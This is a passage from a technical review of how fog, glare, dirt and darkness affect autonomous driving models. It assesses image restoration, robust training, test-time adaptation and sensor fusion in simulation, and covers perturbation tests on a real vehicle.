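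The 0.550 may be too optimistic because Wang and colleagues split each driving sequence at random into training and test images. At 14 km/h and ten images a second, successive daytime images are about 40 centimetres apart, so the enhancer had probably trained on daylight views of almost the same scenes as those in the test.

Their test on another dataset, nuScenes, avoids this problem. They applied SNR-Aware to front-camera images from night scenes and measured 3D detection, which also estimates each object's position. Average precision rose from 0.134 to 0.148 for a camera-only detector and from 0.435 to 0.481 for one that also used radar. The camera-only detector's average position error stayed at 0.79 metres. A planner using that detector would therefore receive a few more objects, but their positions would be no more accurate.

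### Hiding the hazard from the planner

*Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) is the most informative study of planning. Glare or dirt usually spoils only part of an image, and the study examines whether it matters which part. Its benchmark, HIDE, uses 691 nuScenes scenes with a road user ahead, within 35 metres and close to the path that the human driver took. The nearest such road user is a car in 429 scenes and a pedestrian in 170.

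Each scene had glare or a dirty patch added either over the hazard or to one side of it, where it left the hazard visible. The strength and the height in the image were the same in both cases. If only the first placement changes the plan, the cause is the loss of the hazard rather than a general loss of image quality. Other tests used fog, rain and the overexposure that follows a tunnel exit, all of which affect the whole image.

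The evaluation used three vision-language-action models, which plan a path from camera images, the car's motion and a driving instruction. AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive receive four frames covering 1.5 seconds from each of three cameras and plan five seconds ahead. Impromptu-VLA receives only the current front image and plans three seconds ahead. A plan counts as a collision if it overlaps the recorded position of a hazard at the same moment.

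With clear images, 16.1% of AutoVLA's plans collided. Dirt over the hazard raised this to 20.9%, while the same dirt off to the side gave 16.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Moderate glare gave 19.9% over the hazard and 15.7% to the side. Among the plans that collided only when dirt hid the hazard, 92% went farther than the plan made from the clear image, by an average of 5.4 metres. Impromptu-VLA's plans also went slightly farther when the dirt covered the hazard than when it lay to the side, though none collided within the three seconds they covered. Qwen-Drive's plans became 1.1 metres shorter, and its collision rate of 2.4% hardly changed.

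Two models, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA, kept or raised their speed. Guo and Song argue that AutoVLA tends to continue at its current speed, and so reaches stationary cars that the human driver stopped behind. But in their own breakdown, about 92 of AutoVLA's 111 collisions with clear images came from scenes in which it started from a standstill, so its usual mistake was to set off into the vehicle ahead. The instruction in most scenes was to keep going forward. AutoVLA probably follows this instruction unless an obstacle is visible in the image, so it would also go forward when dirt hides the obstacle. Impromptu-VLA has no earlier frames that could show the hazard before the dirt hid it.

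Qwen-Drive may have learned to slow down when something blocks the view ahead, or it may mistake the blockage for an object, since the dirty patch is a dark disc covering more than a quarter of the front image. HIDE cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, Qwen-Drive did not slow down reliably. In simulated fog, it kept its speed and its collision rate rose by 8.7 points. In real night scenes, it slowed by only half a metre when dirt covered the hazard, and its collision rate was 9 points higher than when the dirt was to the side.

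In one exception to the main pattern, moderate glare to the side raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by a statistically significant 2.8 points even though the hazard was still visible. The placement of the damage therefore isn't the only thing that matters for this model.

The duration of the glare also mattered. When strong glare affected only the newest of AutoVLA's four frames, the collision rate was 16.6%, against 20.9% when it affected all four. A model that still has clean recent frames may not need restoration for brief glare.

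### Filling the gap from an earlier frame

Guo and Song's repair builds on that observation and requires no training. It keeps the last clean frame from each camera as a reference and compares each new frame with it, block by block. It flags a block as lost if most of its pixels have newly become saturated, or if its texture has fallen below 35% of the reference's. If the lost blocks cover at most a quarter of the image, the repair copies those blocks from the reference. Otherwise, it replaces the whole frame with the reference. The final version, TRF-G, treats fog separately, because an earlier frame would be foggy too. When more than half the image has lost texture with little saturation, it applies the dark channel prior instead.

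They compared it with other methods on 599 scenes that they had not used to design it. The table gives collision rates in per cent, with dirt and glare placed over the hazard. MoCE-IR is a network that repairs several kinds of image damage, Flare7K++ removes lens flare, and ProPainter fills gaps in video using neighbouring frames.

| Repair | AutoVLA: dirt | AutoVLA: glare | AutoVLA: fog | Qwen-Drive: dirt | Qwen-Drive: glare | Qwen-Drive: fog |
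|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 25.3 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Dark channel prior | 25.4 | 24.8 | 21.2 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| MoCE-IR | 26.2 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Flare7K++ | 26.9 | 25.5 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| ProPainter | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.9 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Reference for every flagged frame | 23.3 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| TRF-G | 21.5 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.2 |

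The methods that used an earlier frame did best against dirt, which makes sense because the covered part of the current image contains no trace of the hazard. The learned networks that used only the current frame barely helped against dirt. TRF-G's advantage is less clear against glare, where MoCE-IR matched it for AutoVLA. Fog did not significantly raise either model's collision rate in these scenes, so little can be learned about repair from the fog columns. The large effect of fog on Qwen-Drive in the original scenes did not recur.

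Some repairs made driving worse. In fog, ProPainter nearly doubled Qwen-Drive's collision rate, from 5.2% to 10.0%. A repair that makes the image look complete can also remove the cue that made a model slow down. On the original scenes with dirt over the hazard, an earlier version of the repair brought Qwen-Drive back to its usual speed. The model's collision rate went from 3.3% to 4.2%, but that difference could be chance.

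TRF-G took 127 milliseconds per image on one processor core, and the learned networks took about 200 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. Either delay alone is long enough to affect driving.

### When the earlier frame is out of date

The reference image in HIDE is two seconds old. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, enough to step off the kerb into the car's path. The old image would still show the pedestrian on the pavement. Guo and Song do not report separate results for moving and stationary hazards. Most of the vehicles AutoVLA hit when given clear images were stationary, so the benchmark may contain many scenes in which an old image is still accurate.

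The car's own movement is a bigger problem at higher speeds. The median speed in HIDE is 1.9 metres per second, so the car typically moved less than 4 metres after the reference frame. At 50 km/h it would move 28 metres. A stopped lorry that appears 40 metres away in the reference frame would then be 12 metres away, but the car needs 23 metres to stop on a dry road. Guo and Song first tried to correct for this movement by warping the old image to the new viewpoint, but collisions fell when they left the correction out, because warping distorted nearby objects. Leaving it out was reasonable at walking pace, but probably wouldn't be at 50 km/h.

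Replacing the whole frame causes another problem. The dirty patch is usually large enough to trigger the replacement, so the model receives the same front image four times, with no movement to show that a pedestrian is walking. The side cameras still supply current images, so a person crossing from one camera's view to another's could appear twice or not at all.

On a real drive the reference could become much older than two seconds, for example if mud stays on the lens for a minute. It could also age while the lens is clean, because the published procedure updates the reference only when it flags nothing in the new frame. The procedure flagged more than 2% of the image in 60% of clean frames, mostly because the scene had changed. As the reference ages, it differs more from the current view, so the procedure flags more and updates less often. In the worst case the car could end up driving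 on an old image even though the lens is clean. This problem cannot show up in HIDE, because the experimenters chose the reference for each scene.

All of HIDE's scores are for plans made on recorded data, so they don't establish whether the repair improves driving. Most of AutoVLA's collisions occur more than three seconds into the plan. Within the first three seconds, dirt over the hazard raised the collision rate by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. A moving car would replace its plan several times before the later collisions happened. New plans might avoid the hazard as it grew in the image and emerged from behind the dirt, or repeat the mistake until it was too late. Guo and Song leave closed-loop tests to future work.

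### Closed-loop tests of restored images

A few closed-loop tests of related methods exist. In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019) trained an end-to-end model in CARLA on three kinds of weather and tested it in heavy daytime rain, which was not among them. A second network translated each rainy image into one of the training weathers before the driving model received it. On routes with traffic and pedestrians, the success rate rose from 14.7% to 44.0% with a standard translation method. For an older driving model, it rose from 0% to 34.7%.

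The best variant reached 60.0%, but it translated each image into all three weathers and used the command with the lowest estimated uncertainty, so part of the extra gain came from choosing among commands. Each figure averages three runs of 25 routes.

This is good evidence that changing only the image can improve driving. However, it mainly shows that translation can help a driving model handle unfamiliar weather, since the model had never trained on heavy rain but the translator had. It doesn't show that translation recovered objects hidden by the rain. Tai and colleagues also report no detection scores, so their results cannot link the gain in driving to a gain in perception.

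*Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Control* (2025) evaluates image repair by its effect on control, in simulated races of a small model car with rain, fog, snow and image noise. One of its repair networks is trained on pairs of corrupted and clean images, and is also trained to produce images that lead to the right control command. This is a sensible response to the FogDrive result, where the most faithful image wasn't the most useful one. A racing track has no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so the task resembles lane keeping more than city driving.

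*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Its network merges the ordinary image with one from a thermal camera and passes the result to an unmodified driving model. In CARLA simulations of dense fog and night-time glare, the success rate rose from 52.4% to 86.5%. The thermal camera supplies information that the ordinary image lacks, so this is not pure restoration. The simulated thermal image is also unrealistically good. CARLA has no physical model of heat, so Guo and colleagues derived the image from the simulator's labels of what each pixel shows, which effectively gives the model the outlines of hidden pedestrians and vehicles.

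The paper's figures are also inconsistent. A more detailed table lists success rates between 91.5% and 96.5% for every combination of town and condition, which cannot average to 86.5%. The reported improvement in detection, from 58.2 to 75.2 mAP, comes from real recordings, so it cannot be compared directly with the simulated driving.

No published closed-loop test appears to measure image quality, detection and driving for the same dehazing or low-light method. An experimenter could run such a test for fog by feeding the output of each of FogDrive's three dehazers to the same driving model in CARLA.

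## Do robust training and extra sensors improve driving in simulation?

Restoration changes the image but not the driving model. Engineers can instead change the model, by training it on more varied images or by letting it adjust itself while it drives. They can also add sensors that fail in different conditions from cameras. Simulator studies report better driving from all three approaches, but few also measured perception, so it is often unclear whether the car drove better because it perceived more.

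### Learning to ignore what changes with the weather

A network trained on one set of recordings can learn patterns that hold only in those recordings. If most of the left turns were recorded in sunshine, for example, it may associate hard shadows with turning left. Domain generalisation means training a model in some conditions so that it works in others it was not trained on. In *Domain Generalization for Vision-based Driving Trajectory Generation* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a driving model on real recordings from Oxford and tested it in CARLA without further training.

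The model has two parts. An encoder compresses the camera image, a route map and the car's speed into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into a path. The training method builds on an idea called invariant risk minimisation, which gives each environment e the loss

R_e + λ·‖∇R_e‖².

R_e is the path error in that environment, ∇R_e is its gradient with respect to the decoder's parameters, and λ weights the second term. The gradient is zero when no small change to the decoder would reduce the error. If it is near zero in every environment, one decoder suits them all, so the encoder cannot be relying on clues that need a different decoder in rain than in sunshine. Training both parts at once proved difficult, so Wang and colleagues first trained the decoder to produce realistic paths, then froze it while they trained the encoder.

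On held-out Oxford recordings, their model's average path error was 0.85 metres, compared with 0.60 metres for the same network with ordinary training. On CARLA recordings, its error was lower, at 0.92 metres against 1.36. The closed-loop results show a similar trade-off. The table gives the success rate and the average speed in metres per second. RIP, an earlier method, runs five models and follows the path that the most pessimistic model scores highest.

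| Method | Clear noon | Wet, cloudy sunset | Hard rain, sunset | Heavy fog, morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% at 8.6 | 50% at 4.5 | 35% at 3.9 | 31% at 9.9 |
| RIP | 86% at 3.6 | 78% at 3.8 | 82% at 3.7 | 76% at 3.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 94% at 5.6 | 82% at 6.8 | 100% at 7.6 | 79% at 5.7 |

The rise from 31% to 79% in heavy fog is large, but some of it may come from driving more slowly. The ordinary model drove faster in fog than in clear air. With half a second of delay and firm braking, a car needs 13 metres to stop from 9.9 metres per second and less than 6 metres from 5.7. RIP did almost as well in fog by driving slowly everywhere. Chance also plays a part, since the new model did better in hard rain than at clear noon. The model has no separate perception output, so the study cannot establish whether it detected the road or the obstacles any better.

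Natan and Miura (2022), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Semantic Depth Cloud Mapping and Multi-agent*, measured both. Their network takes a colour image and a depth map from one camera unit, labels each pixel by type, such as road or pedestrian, and then steers. They trained and tested one version only at clear noon and another in fourteen CARLA weathers. These covered dry, cloudy and wet conditions and three strengths of rain, at noon and at sunset, but no fog or darkness.

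They scored the labels by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true labels agree divided by the area that either covers. In normal traffic, going from one weather condition to fourteen barely changed the IoU (0.883 to 0.878) or the driving score (48.4 to 47.1). When pedestrians stepped out suddenly and traffic lights malfunctioned, the IoU still barely changed (0.880 to 0.879), but the driving score fell from 36.0 to 31.1, more than run-to-run variation would explain.

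The mismatch may arise partly because the IoU was measured on an expert's recorded drives rather than the network's own. An average over whole images can also hide errors that affect driving. In one run in hard rain at sunset, the network labelled the pavement as road and drove onto it.

### Training on damaged images

An easier way to get variety is to degrade existing images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 32 kinds of perturbation, including noise, blur, colour shifts, black rectangles and synthetic fog and snow. They applied them to a network that labels the pixels of rendered street scenes and, separately, to a small end-to-end network that controlled steering and speed on empty roads in two simple simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

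Across the 31 perturbations that both systems faced, the correlation between segmentation IoU and driving success rate in Udacity was only about 0.09. Scattered bright and dark pixels cut the IoU from 0.66 to 0.41, yet the driving network still completed 96% of its runs. Synthetic snow left the IoU at 0.64 but cut the success rate to 30%. Results also varied by simulator, since the success rate with the same snow was 96% in Donkey Car. The segmentation and driving networks are separate and saw different scenes, so these results provide little evidence about whether perception gains carry over to control within one car. However, a team could not have used the segmentation scores to choose which perturbations to train this driving network against.

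For the second part of the study, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave each network one more round of training on perturbed images. The driving network's extra data came from a procedure much like DAgger. The network drove new roads with perturbed images while a rule-based driver, which knew the car's true position, recorded the correct commands. The tests then used the weather effects built into the rendered scenes and into Udacity. Three conditions were common to both systems:

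| Condition | IoU before | IoU after | Driving success before | Driving success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |

Driving also improved in snow, from 35% to 78%, and in two night settings, from 21% to 78%. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper lists seven failures there before retraining, and its other percentages fit a total of 14 roads.

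The retrained driver had also practised on extra roads and recovered from its own mistakes there, which would help in any weather. The 14-point gain in clear air roughly measures that benefit. The gain in fog was three times as large, so the perturbations probably helped too. Retraining on the same roads with clean images would have been a better control. The perturbations included synthetic fog and snow, so the weather in the test wasn't entirely new.

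Retraining also made the car weave more. In clear air, sideways jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2% of lane width. The jitter figure covers only completed runs, and the retrained car completed more of the difficult roads, which may account for some of the increase.

### Adapting while driving

No training set covers every condition, so some researchers use test-time adaptation, which updates a network's parameters during use, without labels. Most such methods come from image classification, where the only goal is a correct label. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* adapts a driving model using one signal from perception and one from planning. It updates only the parameters that rescale and shift the values passed between layers, which are about 30,000 of the 132 million parameters in the model UniAD.

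The perception signal is uncertainty. If the network gives a possible object a confidence of q, its entropy is

H = −q·ln(q) − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q).

The entropy H is highest when the confidence q is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Reducing H moves the network's confidence towards 0 or 1, but doesn't necessarily make its detections more accurate. For example, a dim pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61, and the shortest way to reduce it is to push the confidence towards zero, which removes the pedestrian from the network's detections.

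The planning signal is meant to guard against this. At each step, the method compares the car's actual position with the position the network would have predicted from the previous frame, and penalises the squared distance. It accepts an update only if the update reduces this distance, and it keeps the parameters close to their recent average.

In open-loop tests of UniAD with severe image noise, the two signals worked better together than alone. With the safeguards in place, reducing uncertainty alone undid 19% of the increase in colliding plans but only 1% of the increase in path error. The planning signal alone undid 20% of the increase in path error but made collisions slightly more frequent. The combination undid 35% and 30% respectively.

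These gains may not carry over to closed-loop driving. In a recording, the car's actual position is where a human drove it, so the planning signal contains information about good driving. In a closed loop, the network steers the car. If noise makes the network steer towards the kerb, the plan and the car's position shift together and still agree, so the signal may not reflect the mistake.

The closed-loop test used ten Bench2Drive routes and the same severe noise. The table gives driving scores, followed by the number of routes with a collision.

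| Model | Clean images | Noisy images | Noisy, adapted | Collisions: clean, noisy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 5, 7, 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 6, 7, 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 2, 8, 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 3, 7, 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 2, 4, 3 |

On average, noise lowered the driving score from 71.0 to 50.0 and adaptation raised it to 55.7, recovering 27% of the loss. All five models improved, but most gains were about 5 points, and scores can change by roughly that much when the same model is run again, even on the full set of 220 routes. Where a model had several configurations, the paper reports only the one with the best adapted score. If adaptation had no effect and each model had a single configuration, all five would improve by chance about 3% of the time. If the paper chose the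 better of two configurations for each model, that chance would rise to 13%. The method probably helps a little, and the evidence is strongest for TransFuser++, which had collisions on three fewer routes.

The paper gives no detection scores before and after adaptation, so it cannot show whether perception improved. Its open-loop tests on nuScenes include none of the five models, so planning gains cannot be compared directly with driving gains.

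Gaussian noise also differs from fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. The paper tested fog only in an open loop, where severe synthetic fog raised UniAD's rate of colliding plans from 0.29% to 0.32%. That increase left almost nothing for adaptation to recover, and adaptation lowered the rate to 0.31%.

### Weighting sensors by reliability

Neither retraining nor adaptation can recover an object that left no trace in the image. Another sensor may still detect it, but that helps only if the system relies on the right sensor. Suppose a lidar measures the distance to a stopped car as 40 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre, while a camera in fog gives 50 metres, with a typical error of 10. A plain average gives 45 metres, and the extra 5 metres could delay braking by a quarter of a second at 72 km/h. The standard remedy is to weight each reading by one over its squared error.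 The lidar then counts 100 times as much as the camera, and the estimate is 40.1 metres.

Modern systems apply the same idea to a network's internal features instead of calculated distances. *SAMFusion* (2025) combines an ordinary camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera. The gated camera emits flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which excludes much of the light scattered by nearby fog. A network merges the sensors' features in a view from above, using weights that depend on distance and weather, and then draws boxes around objects. *SAMFusion* only detects objects, so its results don't show whether a car would drive better.

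In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built reliability weighting into a complete driving model, VG-SAF. They assume that damage often affects only part of the input. Mud on one side of the lens, for example, can leave the rest of the image usable, so VG-SAF estimates reliability separately for each part of the camera image and the lidar scan.

It learns these estimates from simulated faults, such as mud, flare, low light, missing lidar returns and a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. The software that adds a fault also records how badly it damaged each pixel, as a number M from 0 to 1. Training pushes the model's uncertainty V at that pixel towards

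V = V_clean · exp(α·M),

where V_clean is its uncertainty for the undamaged input. For most outputs α is 3, so a completely destroyed pixel should be about 20 times as uncertain as a clean one.

The model then multiplies each region's features by exp(−η·V), where η is a learned positive number. With an η of 0.3, for example, a region with V = 1 would keep 74% of its strength and one with V = 12 would keep 3%. A second weight sets the overall share each of the two sensors contributes, with a minimum of 15% per sensor.

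The closed-loop test used the 36 Longest6 routes, with a fault that lasted the whole route. The comparison models were an image-only network, a lidar-only network, a model that gives both sensors fixed equal weights, and TransFuser, which learns how to combine the sensors but does not measure damage. The table gives driving scores, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
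|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only, damaged | 18.4 | 16.8 | not tested |
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A second, undamaged sensor brought no benefit when the model gave its sensors equal weight, so how a model combines its sensors matters as much as how many it has. VG-SAF scored higher than TransFuser in all three comparisons, but this lead is less certain. Each model's scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, which makes the three leads about 1.7 to 2.6 times their standard errors. If TransFuser was trained without simulated faults, some of VG-SAF's lead comes from training with them rather than from its weighting.

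Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with one low-light route. TransFuser labelled the gravel beside the road as drivable and the car left the road at a bend, while VG-SAF distinguished the gravel from the drivable area and the car finished the route. The link from perception to driving is plausible, but this is a single example. The comparison includes no detection scores and no driving scores with undamaged sensors, so it doesn't establish the perception gain or how much of the lost driving performance the weighting recovered.

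The weights also respond less to camera damage than one might want in the dark. Low light made the camera features seven times as uncertain but changed the overall trust in the camera by only 0.01. Even with 90% damage to the camera, its features kept a slightly higher average weight than the lidar's (0.38 against 0.34). The same damage to the lidar reduced the lidar's weight to 0.01. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the two sensors' uncertainty scales are not well matched.

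Another limit of the experiment is that the camera and lidar faults were chosen independently for each route. Real fog degrades both sensors at once, most severely at long range, so there may be no reliable sensor to favour in the regions that matter most.

### Cameras alone or more sensors?

Companies disagree about whether extra sensors are worth having. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. One argument for using only cameras is that they are cheap, whereas lidar still adds cost even though its price has fallen a long way. A company that sells millions of cars with the same cameras can also collect far more varied training data, including data from rare weather, than one with a small fleet of expensive vehicles.

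Sensors can contradict each other. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 40% of obstacles and a radar misses 20%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either one reports an obstacle misses only 8%, but it also brakes for false detections from both sensors. A car that brakes only when both agree avoids most false detections but misses 52% of obstacles, more than it would with the camera alone. Weighting each sensor by its reliability can improve on both rules, but this requires a good estimate of how reliable each sensor is at that moment.

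The best simulation evidence for cameras comes from Natan and Miura, who trained several other models alongside their own. The driving scores are for normal traffic:

| Model | Sensors | Clear noon | Fourteen weathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Camera | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| Natan and Miura | Camera with depth | 48.4 | 47.1 |
| Late fusion | Camera, lidar | 42.8 | 36.9 |
| Geometric fusion | Camera, lidar | 37.3 | 20.4 |
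| TransFuser | Camera, lidar | 35.3 | 16.7 |

The variety of weather hardly affected the camera-only model, while two of the three lidar models lost about half their score. But CARLA's weather doesn't alter lidar data, so the problem must lie in how the models learned to use it. Natan and Miura observed that the lidar models waited at junctions for another vehicle to go first, and didn't move if there was none. They suggest that the lidar features outweighed information about the traffic lights, which a lidar cannot detect. TransFuser also has three times as many parameters as AIM and may have needed more training data. The result is good evidence that adding a sensor can make a driving model worse, but not that lidar is unhelpful in bad weather. The best model in the table also received exact depth from the simulator in addition to an ordinary image.

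The argument for adding sensors is that they fail in different conditions: darkness barely affects lidar, and fog barely affects radar. Guo and Song point out that a camera-only planner has no other source of information about a road user when the image is degraded, so their repair had to use an image from two seconds earlier. In the *DarkDriving* study's test on nuScenes night scenes, a detector that used both radar and cameras had more than three times the average precision of a camera-only detector, whereas enhancing the images improved either detector's precision by only about a tenth. The two detectors differ in design, so radar may not explain the whole gap, and the test measured detection, not driving.

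The best closed-loop evidence that extra sensors help comes from TransFuser, which scored 32.1 with a damaged camera and a working lidar, while the image-only network scored 18.4 with the same kind of camera damage. An earlier study by Guo, Gong and colleagues found a larger gain from a thermal camera, but their simulated thermal image was unrealistically good. A fairer test would run the same planner in fog with and without lidar and radar, and weaken the lidar echoes to match the fog in the camera image.

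Even that test would not address the argument about data. Tao and colleagues trained on about 300,000 frames at two frames a second, or roughly 42 hours of simulated driving. With so little data, an extra sensor may make up for training data that a camera-only model could get from a large fleet, or the larger fusion model may not have enough examples to learn when to rely on each sensor. Either effect could change the ranking with a commercial fleet's data.

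## What do controlled tests on real vehicles show?

A simulator reproduces only the faults and delays that its developers included, so its results need checking on a real car. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) provides the most direct check so far. The team applied 72 perturbations, 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar scans, first to recordings and then to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a public street.

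In other controlled tests, car-safety organisations drive production cars towards a pedestrian dummy in the dark and record whether the cars brake in time. These tests are simpler than the Munich study, but they cover night driving and higher speeds, which it does not.

### Two driving systems on one street

The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand lane. It had no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The car drove at a fixed 20 km/h. At that speed it needs only about 5 metres to stop, assuming the same delay and firm braking as in the earlier fog example.

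One of the two systems was a small end-to-end model based on NVIDIA's 2016 steering network. It had no control over speed, so it could steer around a parked car but not brake for one. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it on 150 drives along the same street in autumn and tested it in winter.

The other system was a modular stack called Autoware Mini. It removes the ground from each lidar scan, groups the remaining points into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. A planner then uses the boxes and a detailed map to choose a path around parked vehicles. Satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres located the car on the map, so the system used lidar mainly to find obstacles.

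The open-loop tests used a recording of a 128-second drive. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how far the camera network's steering commands changed when they perturbed the images. For the lidar stack, they measured the share of original detections that remained after the perturbation and how far the remaining boxes moved. All these measures compare each system's output with its own output on clean data, not with a human driver or the true positions of objects.

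Before driving, the researchers replayed recordings on the car's computers to find out which perturbations ran fast enough. The camera delivered 30 images a second and the lidar 5 scans, which left 33 milliseconds for each image and 200 for each scan. Five camera perturbations were too slow, including rain at 40 milliseconds and fog at 288, so the camera network never drove the car in synthetic fog.

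Detailed physical simulations of snow took as long as 36 seconds for a single lidar scan. Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the slow weather models with a faster method that removes points at random, keeping exponentially fewer as distance increases, as happens to light in fog. They also added false echoes close to the car. In real fog, however, the weakest echoes disappear first, so a dark car could vanish while a reflective sign beside it remains. They also did not match the strength of the effect to a visibility in metres, so the results don't measure performance in fog of a known density.

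### Steering errors on recordings and on the road

On the street, the experimenters tested each perturbation at its strongest level first and, if the car failed, tried weaker levels until it succeeded. Failures included hitting a parked car, leaving the road, turning too much or too little in a bend, and steering so wildly at the start that the run could not begin. Of the 36 camera perturbations that ran fast enough, 15 caused a failure at some level.

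The next table covers the perturbations closest to poor visibility and two image filters. The middle column gives the typical change in steering-wheel angle on the recording (root mean square over all five levels).

| Camera perturbation | Change in steering, open loop | Strongest level at which the car finished (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 93° | 1 |
| Sun glare | 65° | 2 |
| Frost | 60° | 1 |
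| Raindrops | 51° | 5 |
| Darkening | 43° | 4 |
| Smoke | 36° | 4 |
| Blur, as through rippled glass | 27° | 2 |
| Snow | 26° | 5 |
| High-pass filter | 18° | 4 |

The open-loop measure correctly identified the worst effects. Snowflakes, glare and frost changed the steering most and also caused failures at most levels. The measure was much less useful for effects that changed the steering less. Raindrops changed the steering nearly three times as much as the high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes broad areas of light and shade. Yet the car finished the route with the strongest raindrops, while with the strongest high-pass filter it hit something after completing 96% of the route.

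The high-pass filter changed the steering by about the same amount at every level, but the car finished at level 4 and crashed at level 5. This contrast is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the 119 drives in this part of the study amount to about one for each combination of perturbation and level, and a small difference in the car's starting position might have reversed either result. The rippled-glass blur is better evidence, because it changed the steering only slightly more than snow did, but the car oversteered at all three of the strongest levels.

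How the car drove with this blur also helps to explain the mismatch. In its one successful run, the car strayed further sideways on average than with any other camera perturbation, although its steering was not especially jerky. Equalising the image's brightness levels produced the jerkiest steering in the study, but the car completed the route at the perturbation's strongest level. This fits the earlier point that a steady bias does more harm than a changing error with the same average.

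### Lidar detections that come and go

The lidar stack failed more often. Of the 20 lidar perturbations that the team drove with, 16 caused a failure at some level, usually a collision. The number of detections that survived on the recording was a poor guide to which ones would do so:

| Lidar perturbation | Detections kept, open loop | Result on the street (three levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random thinning, first method | 74% | Finished at the strongest level |
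| Fog (shortcut) | 77% | Crashed at every level |
| Strong sunlight | 79% | Finished only at the weakest level |
| Rain (shortcut) | 91% | Failed at every level |
| Uniform noise | 94% | Finished at the middle level, crashed at the strongest |
| Impulse noise | 96% | Failed at every level |
| Random thinning, second method | 97% | Finished only at the weakest level |

The percentages are averages over the three levels. The first thinning method left only 65% of detections at its most damaging level, but the car still completed the route. Uniform noise, which shifts points by random amounts, left at least 90% of detections at every level, but at one level the car crashed after a tenth of the route.

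Lambertenghi and colleagues blame flickering detections. They saw parked vehicles briefly disappear and reappear between scans, and suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path. This agrees with the simulation by Piazzoni and colleagues, in which long gaps in detection mattered more than the total share of missed frames. A car that misses 6% of scans one at a time misses one roughly every three seconds, but if it misses three in a row, it travels more than 3 metres while the planner has no obstacle listed, which is far enough to start steering back towards a parked car.

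The explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure how long the gaps were. The stack detected vehicles within 5 metres at least 94% of the time under every perturbation, but this figure covers only runs that the car finished, so it cannot show what happened before a crash. The team also points out that the car was often further off its usual path before a failure than in successful runs. However, the failed runs used stronger perturbations, which could have pushed the car off its path without any flicker.

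False obstacles could be another cause. The open-loop score measures how many real detections survive, so new false ones don't affect it. Random thinning only removes points, but noise can move them into empty space and create a false obstacle that the planner tries to avoid. All nine perturbations that mainly scatter points or add false ones caused a failure at some level, compared with three of the six that only remove points. This comparison is small and was made after the fact, but it suggests that a score that included false detections might have predicted the driving better.

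Delay is a third possibility. Adding noise only to the points on nearby vehicles took more than 100 milliseconds per scan, because the software first had to find those vehicles, so the planner worked from older data. This may explain some of the harm, but it can't explain all of it, since impulse noise took little more than a millisecond to add and still caused a failure at every level.

The car finished with the thinning method that removed more detections and crashed with the one that removed fewer, which is another reason for caution. Many of the lidar crashes also happened at the same place early in the route, whatever the perturbation. The stack may have had very little room there even with clean data, and the study does not report how often it crashed without any perturbation.

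### How much the recordings predicted

Lambertenghi and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the open-loop measures and the results on the street. For the camera network, larger steering errors on the recording correlated with higher failure rates at 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). For the lidar stack, lost detections correlated with failures at 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61). The distance the remaining boxes had moved correlated only weakly with failures, at 0.19, which could be chance.

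The researchers conclude that recordings give limited guidance, partly because none of the five settings with the largest camera error were among the five with the highest failure rate. That comparison is too harsh on recordings. With about one drive per setting, a failure rate is either 0 or 100%, and 36 camera settings tie for the highest rate, so which five count as the worst is largely arbitrary.

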